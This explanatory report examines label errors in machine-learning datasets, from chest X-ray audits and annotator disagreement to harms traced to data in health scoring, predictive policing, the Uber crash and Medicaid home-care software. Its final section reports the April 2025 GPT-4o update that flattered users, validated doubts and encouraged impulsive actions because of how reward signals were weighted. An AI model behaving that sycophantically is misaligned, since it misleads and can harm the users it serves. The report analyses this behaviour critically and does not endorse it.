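The labels in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, come from programs that read the radiologists' reports. If a report does not mention a disease, developers usually treat the disease as absent. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists re-examine 2,160 of the X-rays. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them, but the labels recorded it in only 14 of those (1.3%).

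Of the 1,066 missed cases, radiologists explicitly ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 and did not mention one in the other 1,011. Hospital radiologists often leave out a stable condition unrelated to the reason for the X-ray. A program could therefore read every report correctly and still produce the wrong label.

The labels are probably better than this in the dataset as a whole. Of the 2,160 X-rays in the sample, 1,998 had the label "No Finding", so most cases had unremarkable reports. The researchers also chose the sample so that half of the X-rays would show an enlarged heart. Nearly half of the "No Finding" X-rays showed one largely because of that choice, so this proportion can't be applied to patients in general.

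Reports are more complete for some other conditions. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels from people who read only the report with labels from people who looked at the image. Out of about 650 cases, the two report readers marked fluid around the lungs in 92 and 93, and the two image readers marked it in 122 and 114.

The programs also misread reports, for instance by overlooking a "no" before the name of a disease. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such mistakes explain many of the wrong labels in MIMIC-CXR and a similar dataset, CheXpert. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 CheXpert labels. One rejected 61 and the other 60, including 51 that both rejected. The sample was small and stratified, so the error rate in the full dataset may differ.

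### Why an error rate is not a rate of harm

None of these audits traced a wrong label to an injury. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues could not even measure how label errors affected a model, because the report-based labels in their sample identified too few enlarged hearts to train one. The audits also cover public research datasets, and the private data used to train commercial products may be better or worse.

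An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, so the missed motorcycle beside the car counts no more than a missed car parked far away. Errors in one direction can do more damage than a larger number of balanced errors, as the pedestrian example with 4% wrong labels showed. But a dataset can also have many errors that make little difference to a particular decision. When Penquitt and colleagues added 40% more objects to COCO, the ranking of the six detectors they tested barely changed.

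A low error rate does not guarantee safety, because proxy labels such as the cost of care can pass an audit if they are recorded accurately.

### How much repair can fix

A tool can flag an unlabelled pedestrian only if its detector proposes a box there. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, one detector's proposals covered 186 of 330 pedestrian errors and another's covered 260, leaving 44% and 21% undetected. With smaller pedestrians included, up to 66% went undetected.

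Penquitt and colleagues tested three published error-finding tools on real label errors. All three did worse than a simple method that takes an object detector's boxes that match no label and ranks them by confidence. On KITTI, the simple method found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its flags were correct. ObjectLab, the best of the three tools, found 34%, and 41% of its flags were correct. Earlier researchers had tested such tools mainly on artificial errors, which seem to be easier to find.

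Human review can make a dataset worse if too little work goes into it. The KITTI researchers asked 11 people a single question about each box, "Is the object a pedestrian?", which took 38 seconds of work per box in total. This introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers concluded that low-quality review adds more errors than it removes. The single question leaves people to decide whether someone sitting down or riding a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Asking separately about the human and the activity, and collecting extra answers on doubtful boxes, took 78 seconds per box and introduced far fewer errors.

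Deleting every flagged label is also risky, because detectors tend to flag rare cases when the model was trained on few of them. Chibane and colleagues give an example in which one class makes up 10% of the dataset and each class has five wrong labels. The ten examples that the detector rated least trustworthy all came from the rare class. If that class were wheelchair users, deleting its correct labels would create a coverage gap. After the researchers calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it is right, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

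Software can also replace suspicious labels without human review. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, repeatedly blend a model's predictions with the recorded labels. On average, this reduced the error rate by about 25%, so most of the errors remained. The method changes labels only after the model's loss has settled, because an immature model can add its own mistakes to the dataset and then train on them.

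### When annotators disagree

An auditor must know the right answers to count errors, but careful people may disagree about them. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* cites a study of chest X-rays in which agreement between readers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 depending on the disease. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. People also disagree about whether a comment is toxic and how much pain a face shows.

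Many developers treat disagreement between annotators as error and combine their labels to remove it. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. This is a strong argument for voting on questions with one correct answer, such as whether a box contains a human, provided that the annotators don't tend to make the same mistakes.

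Other researchers argue that disagreement between annotators can contain information that is lost when their labels are reduced to one. Suppose five radiologists label a large set of scans. Two of them always mark a certain kind of faint shadow as suspicious, and the other three never do. A majority vote labels every scan with this kind of shadow "clear", so the model learns to give these scans almost zero probability of being suspicious.

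The developers could instead train on the share of votes, known as a soft label. Each of these scans then counts as 40% suspicious and 60% clear, and the loss for a model that gives probability p is −0.4 ln p − 0.6 ln(1 − p). The loss is lowest when p is 0.4, so the model learns to give these scans a 40% probability of being suspicious. A hospital that recalls every patient with a predicted probability above 10% would recall these patients if it used this model, but not if it used the one trained on majority votes. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* warns that majority votes may miss findings that are hard to label but critical.

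The vote does less damage if the disagreement is random. If each of the five radiologists has a 40% probability of marking such a scan, a majority will mark about 32% of these scans, and the model will learn that probability instead of 40%. The chance of disease isn't 40% in either case. The two radiologists who always see something suspicious may be right about every patient or about none, and only further tests could show how often they are right.

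The statistical framework by Chew and colleagues adds a term, δ, to the three parts of the error to separate differences of view from mistakes. This term represents an annotator's stable view of a particular item. In their example of δ, one person twice labels "You're being ridiculous" as offensive, another twice labels it as not offensive, and both stand by their answers when they review them.

The labels for "Whatever you say, boss" follow the same pattern, but here both annotators believe sarcasm is offensive, and one failed to notice it. That is ρ, the annotator's stable habit. The labels alone don't distinguish the two cases, so researchers need to ask the annotators to review their own answers.

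Chew and colleagues applied the framework to a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. The researchers then estimated how much the chance of accepting an answer varied with each factor:

| Source of variation | Variance |
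|---|---|
| The person reviewing the answer | 1.16 |
| The pair of sentences | 0.94 |
| The combination of reviewer and writer | 0.23 |
| The person who wrote the answer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators account for more of the variation than the sentences do, and that VariErr's annotators hold different but coherent interpretations. If the sentences accounted for most of it, it would make sense to assume that each question has one correct answer and that some questions are just harder.

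The figures do not clearly show that reviewers interpret the sentences differently. The sentences account for nearly as much variation as the reviewers, and some reviewers may just be stricter than others. Better evidence for different interpretations is that certain people consistently accept each other's answers, but this accounts for only a quarter as much variation as the sentences. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that even this pattern could come from a shared shortcut or similar training.

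Chew and colleagues recommend improving the items and the instructions if hard or unclear items cause most of the disagreement between annotators. A single agreed label is then reasonable. They recommend keeping all the labels and testing the model against the full range of answers if the annotators have different but stable views.

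## Interviews with developers and annotators: where the errors come from

An audit can count the wrong labels in a dataset but seldom shows why they are wrong, so researchers have interviewed developers and annotators to find out. In 2020 a team at Google interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and road safety. The team's paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding problems caused by an earlier problem in the data.

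Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more. The table shows how many reported each of the four triggers.

| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable physical conditions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
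| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

The regional figures are rough, since 12.5% of the American group is two people. Still, a plausible reason for the differences is that developers in India and Africa mostly had to collect new data through partners such as clinics and farmers, while the Americans could often use existing datasets.

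### Missing poachers and wrong insurance decisions

One interviewee in India had worked on a model that predicted where poachers would strike. After deployment, patrollers told the team that the predicted places were wrong. The developers learned from working through the problem with them that most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrols were already short of resources, so following the model could have concentrated them in a few areas and left poachers free to work elsewhere.

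A standard test might not have revealed the fault. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that a model can fit a narrow set of records perfectly and still fail outside it. The patrollers apparently knew what was missing, so the team could have had better data by asking them earlier. In many of the projects, developers consulted such experts only to collect data or to find out why a model had failed.

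Another interviewee trained models on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, using them as proxy labels for whether a claim was valid. The interviewee estimated that 10–15% of these decisions were wrong. The developers could not correct them, and two assessors might disagree about the same claim anyway. It is unclear from the interview whether the mistakes mostly went against customers.

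### Data that was too clean

Many of the cascades began with something other than wrong labels, such as gaps in what the training data covered. Some developers had trained models for detecting eye disease on clean images, and the models failed on images with small specks of dust. Another developer warned that a model can mistake a blurred image, or one with a drop of oil on it, for cancer. Removing poor images from a dataset can create this kind of gap, so a few developers put noisy images back in.

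In other cases the data was adequate until conditions changed. Wind or rain could move a traffic camera slightly, and the model would stop detecting violations. A model that compared satellite images from before and after a landslide could mistake new houses or roads for landslides. Such problems took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a summary for Google's research blog, lists training on clean data for use in messy conditions among the most common causes of cascades.

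Developers had little incentive to prevent these problems, because they got publications and jobs for building models, not for working on data. The people who collected the data often had even less reason to take care. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of how good her records were. In another health project, 25–30% of the recordings were too short to use because doctors did not want to run the test for long enough. A few field workers made data up. One team got its collectors to be more careful by showing them the quality of their data as they entered it.

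The 92% figure counts practitioners who reported at least one cascade, not AI projects that harmed someone. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, chose difficult fields and asked about data problems. Their definition of a cascade also covers very different losses. A robotics team that lost four months of data because its partners changed the format counts as much as a team whose model misled patrols. The paper lists harm to communities among the consequences but does not measure it, and its most serious examples mainly describe what could have happened.

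### Eighteen problems in driving data

Saeeda and colleagues looked more closely at labelling in the car industry. Between October 2024 and April 2025, they held 19 interviews with 20 experts from European carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. They sorted the problems that came up most often into 18 types.

| Dimension | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
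| Accuracy | Wrong class; inaccurate box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; errors from human or software bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who don't know the purpose; faulty hand-offs; too little review and logging; no shared standards; labels that don't match across sensors |

At least seven of these, such as faulty hand-offs and the lack of a feedback loop, are problems with how companies organise the work. The list therefore mixes errors with their causes, and some types overlap, so it helps explain where errors come from but is a poor basis for counting them.

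Interviewees complained most often about instructions, under both accuracy and consistency. An expert at an annotation company said that annotators "should not have to read 140 pages" of guidelines. Long guidelines can still leave out important information. In one project, annotators had to mark "relevant" pedestrians, but the guidelines did not define the word, so each annotator interpreted it differently. Guidelines also cannot cover situations that nobody has foreseen, so annotators need a way to ask about them. A quality expert said that teams often could not change their approach during a project, so they repeated the same mistakes.

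Annotators also often don't know what their labels are for. According to one machine learning expert, annotators say they could do better work if they knew. Even how a box should be drawn can depend on its purpose. An expert at a carmaker warned against boxes that are too small, because underestimating an object's size causes problems in collision avoidance. In the KAIST pedestrian data, however, boxes that were too large caused most of the damage at night. An annotator who knows only that the box should be "accurate" cannot tell which mistake is worse.

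This information gets lost or altered as instructions pass between companies. It can also get lost within one company, when people explain the details in a meeting and then forget them. Many of the resulting errors remain because checking every label by hand costs too much. Software that proposes labels is meant to reduce the work, but one researcher said annotators trusted it too much and "rubber-stamped" its suggestions.

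Four practitioners reviewed the finished list and found it useful, and one compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that safety engineers compile. They considered systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases the most damaging. This is informed opinion, not a measurement of how the errors affect a model. Saeeda and colleagues write that their study "demonstrates" that annotation errors lower the quality of perception models, but interviews cannot demonstrate that, and they themselves call for studies that compare each type of error with model performance.

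### Deadlines, training and tiredness

Most of those interviewees were engineers, managers or researchers, so much of what they said about annotators was second-hand. For their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Many of these workers rate search results or chatbot answers for contractors of large technology companies.

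Employers gave 69% of the workers an average time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker had five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, and was not paid for extra time. Only 14% found it completely clear how their employer assessed them, while 36% found it very unclear. The same share called their training ineffective. A fact checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work.

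The report's summary states that 87% of the workers "regularly" get tasks for which they lack adequate training, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". This happened several times a week or more for 46% of the workers, and at least once a month but less than several times a week for another 37%.

The survey is an advocacy source, and the organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with complaints. It also covers only one country, whereas data workers are disproportionately in the Global South, according to the German development agency GIZ (2026). But *Advancing Data Equity* (2025) provides some independent support for the complaint about speed. Its survey of people who develop language technology found that about 32% judge annotators partly by how fast they work. Quality and accuracy were among the criteria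 respondents rated highest, though a former annotator said that deadlines had mattered more in practice.

Tiredness is another likely cause of errors. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators of political tweets reported that the quality of their work dropped significantly after two hours. This was their impression, and the paper's account gives no error rate for the later hours.

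When annotators take shortcuts, they make systematic errors rather than the random slips that fatigue may cause. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and some described annotators who judged a text's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it carefully.

### When software suggests the label

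Many developers now have a program propose labels and ask people to check them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this in a randomised experiment, in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong on purpose.

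The workers caught 82% of the errors where a figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's rules. In one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of the workers did. People can evidently check whether a number matches a table, but they are much less reliable when the mistake looks plausible.

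A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or because the workers were already doing their best. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. When workers had to enter the right value for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

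Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show whether people would have done better without them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to sort excerpts from community conversations into themes such as vaccine hesitancy, and showed only some of them a language model's suggestions. The suggestions did not save time. In the main set of conversations, people averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

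The suggestions moved the annotators' answers strongly towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to test the model, its measured performance rose significantly because the annotators had seen its answers, although the model itself had not improved. The themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the new labels were not necessarily wrong. On questions with a right answer, however, annotators influenced in this way would copy the model's errors into the labels used to test it.

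Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found annotators' errors are more systematic when they start from a program's suggestions than when they work without them. Annotators who see the same suggestions may therefore make the same errors, so checking whether they agree offers little protection.

### Annotators who use AI without permission

Some annotators choose to use AI for their work. The news site 404 Media reported that multiple contractors who helped train OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work (Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). According to Futurism, a spokeswoman for Mercor, which supplies such contractors, told the Wall Street Journal that some had used AI to rate the output of AI models. Neither report gives figures for how often this happens.

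In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often people used ChatGPT for studies on Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with records of those people's 712,930 submissions. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study, it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. The rate did not rise noticeably between December 2022 and February 2026.

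The true rate could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services, or lower, because the sample contained only regular ChatGPT users. Commercial labelling may also differ from research studies. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that AI has replaced most human annotators on such platforms.

Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small dataset that includes one of them could contain many more chatbot labels than average. The researchers who ran the studies were unlikely to notice. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and clear instructions not to use AI. More than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check.

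### From the annotator to the organisation

Harvey and colleagues combined their ten interviews with a review of 132 papers and identified five sources of annotation problems. They use "error" more narrowly than most researchers, to mean cases where the annotator did not follow the instructions.

| Source | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator overlooks a clearly visible pedestrian | Retrain, give feedback or exclude the annotator |
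| Ambiguity | The instructions don't cover people on scooters | Improve the instructions |
| Impossibility | An image is too dark to show whether a shape is a person | Reprocess or remove the data |
| Subjectivity | Annotators have different ideas of what is offensive | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Identity | A chatbot answers a question about human preferences | Exclude the annotator |

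Only the first of these is a failure to follow instructions, and even that may result from a deadline or a long shift. The remedies also need care, because removing every image that is too dark to label would leave a gap in the data's coverage of night-time conditions.

The interviewees thus place much of the blame on the organisation that wrote the instructions, set the deadline and decided how much checking to pay for, rather than on the individual annotator. Workers have an obvious interest in this explanation, but many of the managers and engineers who spoke to Saeeda's and Harvey's teams also blamed unclear instructions and missing information, even though they had no such interest. Their agreement makes the explanation more credible, although all these samples are small and nobody has measured what share of wrong labels it accounts for.

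Interviews can help investigators find root causes, because an investigator who stops at "the annotator missed the pedestrian" may overlook a time limit that made such misses likely. But interviews cannot establish that a longer limit would have prevented a particular harm.

Blaming annotation errors on the wrong cause can leave the labels as bad as before. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated widespread disagreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were ambiguous, new annotators would have disagreed just as much. Having annotators label some of the same items again later would help distinguish careless work from ambiguous instructions, but only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research report doing this.

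## Case reports: harms traced to data in deployed systems

Researchers, accident investigators and courts have examined a few AI systems that had already affected real people, though often without access to the training data.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so they use software to find those who need it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The program gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% automatically qualified to be considered for the extra help.

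The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared how sick Black and White patients with the same score were, mainly by counting chronic conditions such as diabetes. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

The program was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because Black patients had less access to care. The cost records were accurate, so the fault was in using cost as a proxy for health needs.

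The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate the effect on access to extra help. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, so any difference in results must have come from the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients by predicted risk when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

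The new label still left the share of Black patients well below the 46.5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which a model can only estimate in advance. The number of recorded conditions is also an imperfect label, because doctors can't diagnose people they don't see. If Black patients have less access to care, their records may list fewer conditions than they have.

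*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical center. The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias, which partly answers this concern. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

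*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Cost would suit an insurer that only wanted to predict which patients will be expensive, but it was the wrong label for deciding who is ill enough to need help.

The study measured who qualified for help, so we don't know how many of the patients who missed out became sicker as a result. But losing access to care is itself a harm, and the evidence that the label caused it is unusually strong. The developers could have prevented much of it, because the records needed for a better label already existed.

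### Arrest records and police patrols

Predictive policing programs use past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Many of these records come from arrests, which are a proxy label for crime. Arrests depend on where police were looking as well as where crimes occurred.

Suppose a city has ten patrols and two districts, A and B, with the same amount of crime. Each patrol records ten offences a week in either district. The police have always patrolled A more heavily, so last week's records show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to these records sends six to A and four to B. The patrols again record 60 and 40 offences, which seems to confirm that A has more crime, although the two districts have the same amount.

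The error grows if the program sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime. A has 160 recorded offences after one week and 1,060 after ten, while B stays at 40. Even if B had twice as much crime as A, the records would not show it, because no patrol goes there.

A small real difference can grow in the same way. Suppose A has 20% more crime than B, so each patrol records 12 offences in A and 10 in B. The city starts with five patrols in each district, then assigns each week's patrols in proportion to the previous week's records. The first week's records show 60 offences in A and 50 in B, so A gets more patrols, which then record more of its crime. The ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by a factor of 1.2 each week. After ten weeks, A has 86% of the patrols but only 55% of the crime.

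*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. It also shows that reports from the public weaken the loop without removing it. If residents in the last example report another 60 offences a week in A and 50 in B, A's share of patrols settles at about 59%, which is much better than 86% but still higher than its share of crime.

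Their remedy is to change the records before the program uses them, giving less weight to offences that patrols find in heavily patrolled districts. In the first example, dividing the recorded offences by the number of patrols gives ten per patrol in both districts, which removes the false difference. Reweighting does not work in a district with no patrols, which is a coverage gap, because it cannot recover offences that nobody recorded.

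The evidence from real cities is less complete. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing and had a documented history of unlawful or biased police practices. They call records shaped by such practices "dirty data". Some of these records are false, such as the record of an arrest made after an officer planted evidence, while others accurately record an arrest that the police would not have made in another neighbourhood.

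Researchers studied whether dirty police data had entered predictive systems in three jurisdictions. In Chicago, it went directly into one. In New Orleans, they inferred a very high risk that it had or could. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public for them to assess the risk properly. None of the three case studies shows how many people the police stopped or arrested because of a prediction.

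Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a popular predictive policing program, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) reports that they found the program reinforced existing inequities by marking predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Because this was a simulation, it is evidence of what the algorithm does with biased records, not of what officers did with its forecasts.

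Better data alone would probably not prevent the harm. A developer could train on surveys of crime victims instead of arrests, but the system would still need protection against the feedback loop if new arrests entered the data. The police patrolled some neighbourhoods too heavily before they had any software, and many of the same arrests might have happened without it. In most cases, the data is therefore better described as a contributing cause than as the root cause.

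### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a human operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

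The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
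| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Misclassifying her need not have been fatal, since a car should avoid a bicycle too, but the software's design made the error much more serious. The software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but ignored those positions whenever the object's classification changed. Each change therefore made the software treat Herzberg as a new object with no history, even though she was walking steadily across the road. The designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

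The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over. Uber had also limited how hard the software could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 m/s³). At 44 mph, a car within these limits needs about 40 metres to stop, so it must start braking about two seconds before it would reach the pedestrian.

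The car itself could brake harder than this. Police determined that it could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres from its speed at the time. It was roughly that far from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual impact speed of 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favorable result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

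The operator, who was the last safeguard, spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up for about five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

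The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety management for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to address their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seems reliable. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had switched from two operators per car to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

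The NTSB did not list training data in its probable cause or contributing factors. Its account of the software doesn't establish that the classifier had trained on too few similar examples, though this is plausible because few people push bicycles across a dark road away from a crosswalk. We would expect the repeated changes of classification from a model with too few such examples, but also from a model with good training data and poor sensor readings.

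Better training data might have saved Herzberg, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian. It could also have predicted her path despite misclassifying her if it had kept her earlier positions. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and made many other changes. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Because Uber changed so much at once, this result does not show how much of the improvement came from better classification.

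### Home-care cuts in Arkansas and Idaho

In January 2016, Arkansas began using software to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people would receive through Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Until then, nurses had set the hours using their own judgement. The Arkansas Department of Human Services adopted a method called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups by their answers to a health assessment and assigns each group a set number of hours.

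Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat and dress, had received 56 hours of care a week. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software cut this to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts, reports that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced them. Some of the lawyer's clients got bed sores or had to lie in their own waste.

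A lawsuit forced the state and its supplier to inspect the software. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that they found errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which had led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people on the programme. Officials had missed the errors despite continuing complaints. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it, according to a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas. In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the method produced different results for the same person.

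The program applied rules that people had written, and someone had implemented some of those rules incorrectly. These were programming errors rather than annotation errors, so perfect training labels would not have helped. A programmer could have found the problem by comparing the software's output with the intended rules for a sample of patients.

The software errors can't explain all the cuts either. If they affected 19% of 8,000 people, they affected about 1,500, far fewer than the 4,000 who faced cuts. Many of the other cuts must have come from the method itself or from the number of hours the state assigned to each group. The state defended the method as more objective than the nurses' decisions and pointed out that some people's hours had increased. Brant Fries, who designed the method, also defended it but called the way Arkansas introduced it "really stupid", according to an article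 republished by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. He had recommended letting people keep their existing hours or reducing them gradually.

Idaho's similar program did have a data fault. From 2011, it calculated a budget for each disabled person's care, and some budgets fell by as much as 42%. According to IHPI's article, the state started with deeply flawed data, threw most of it away and built the formula from the rest. Brown and colleagues report that, after a trial, a judge found the dataset was small and unrepresentative. The formula could therefore be wrong for groups of people the data barely covered.

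Assessors also copied large amounts of information by hand, which the judge said created a "high likelihood of human error". Idaho knew it had to update the tool each year to reflect current costs, but it did not. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, told the US Senate that even the system's creators could not explain its unfair results.

Better data would probably have made Idaho's budgets more accurate, but it would not have solved the legal problem. The court ruled the system unconstitutional because people could not properly understand or challenge its decisions. An effective appeal process might also have corrected wrong budgets before anyone lost care. There is strong evidence that the data was bad but weaker evidence of how much harm it caused, because the court did not determine how much of each person's cut came from the data.

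Mistakes of this kind may become more common. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are using AI to help check who qualifies for Medicaid and food aid as those checks become stricter and more frequent. Eligible people can lose their benefits over a small discrepancy between two applications. Such a discrepancy would be an error in one person's information, which a system can mishandle even if its training data is perfect. In a Michigan case covered by WNYC, a disabled woman's lawyer blamed an IT error for the state's refusal to give her Medicaid.

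### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

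OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

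A new signal can have this effect even if none of the ratings are wrong. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and users' ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.74. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

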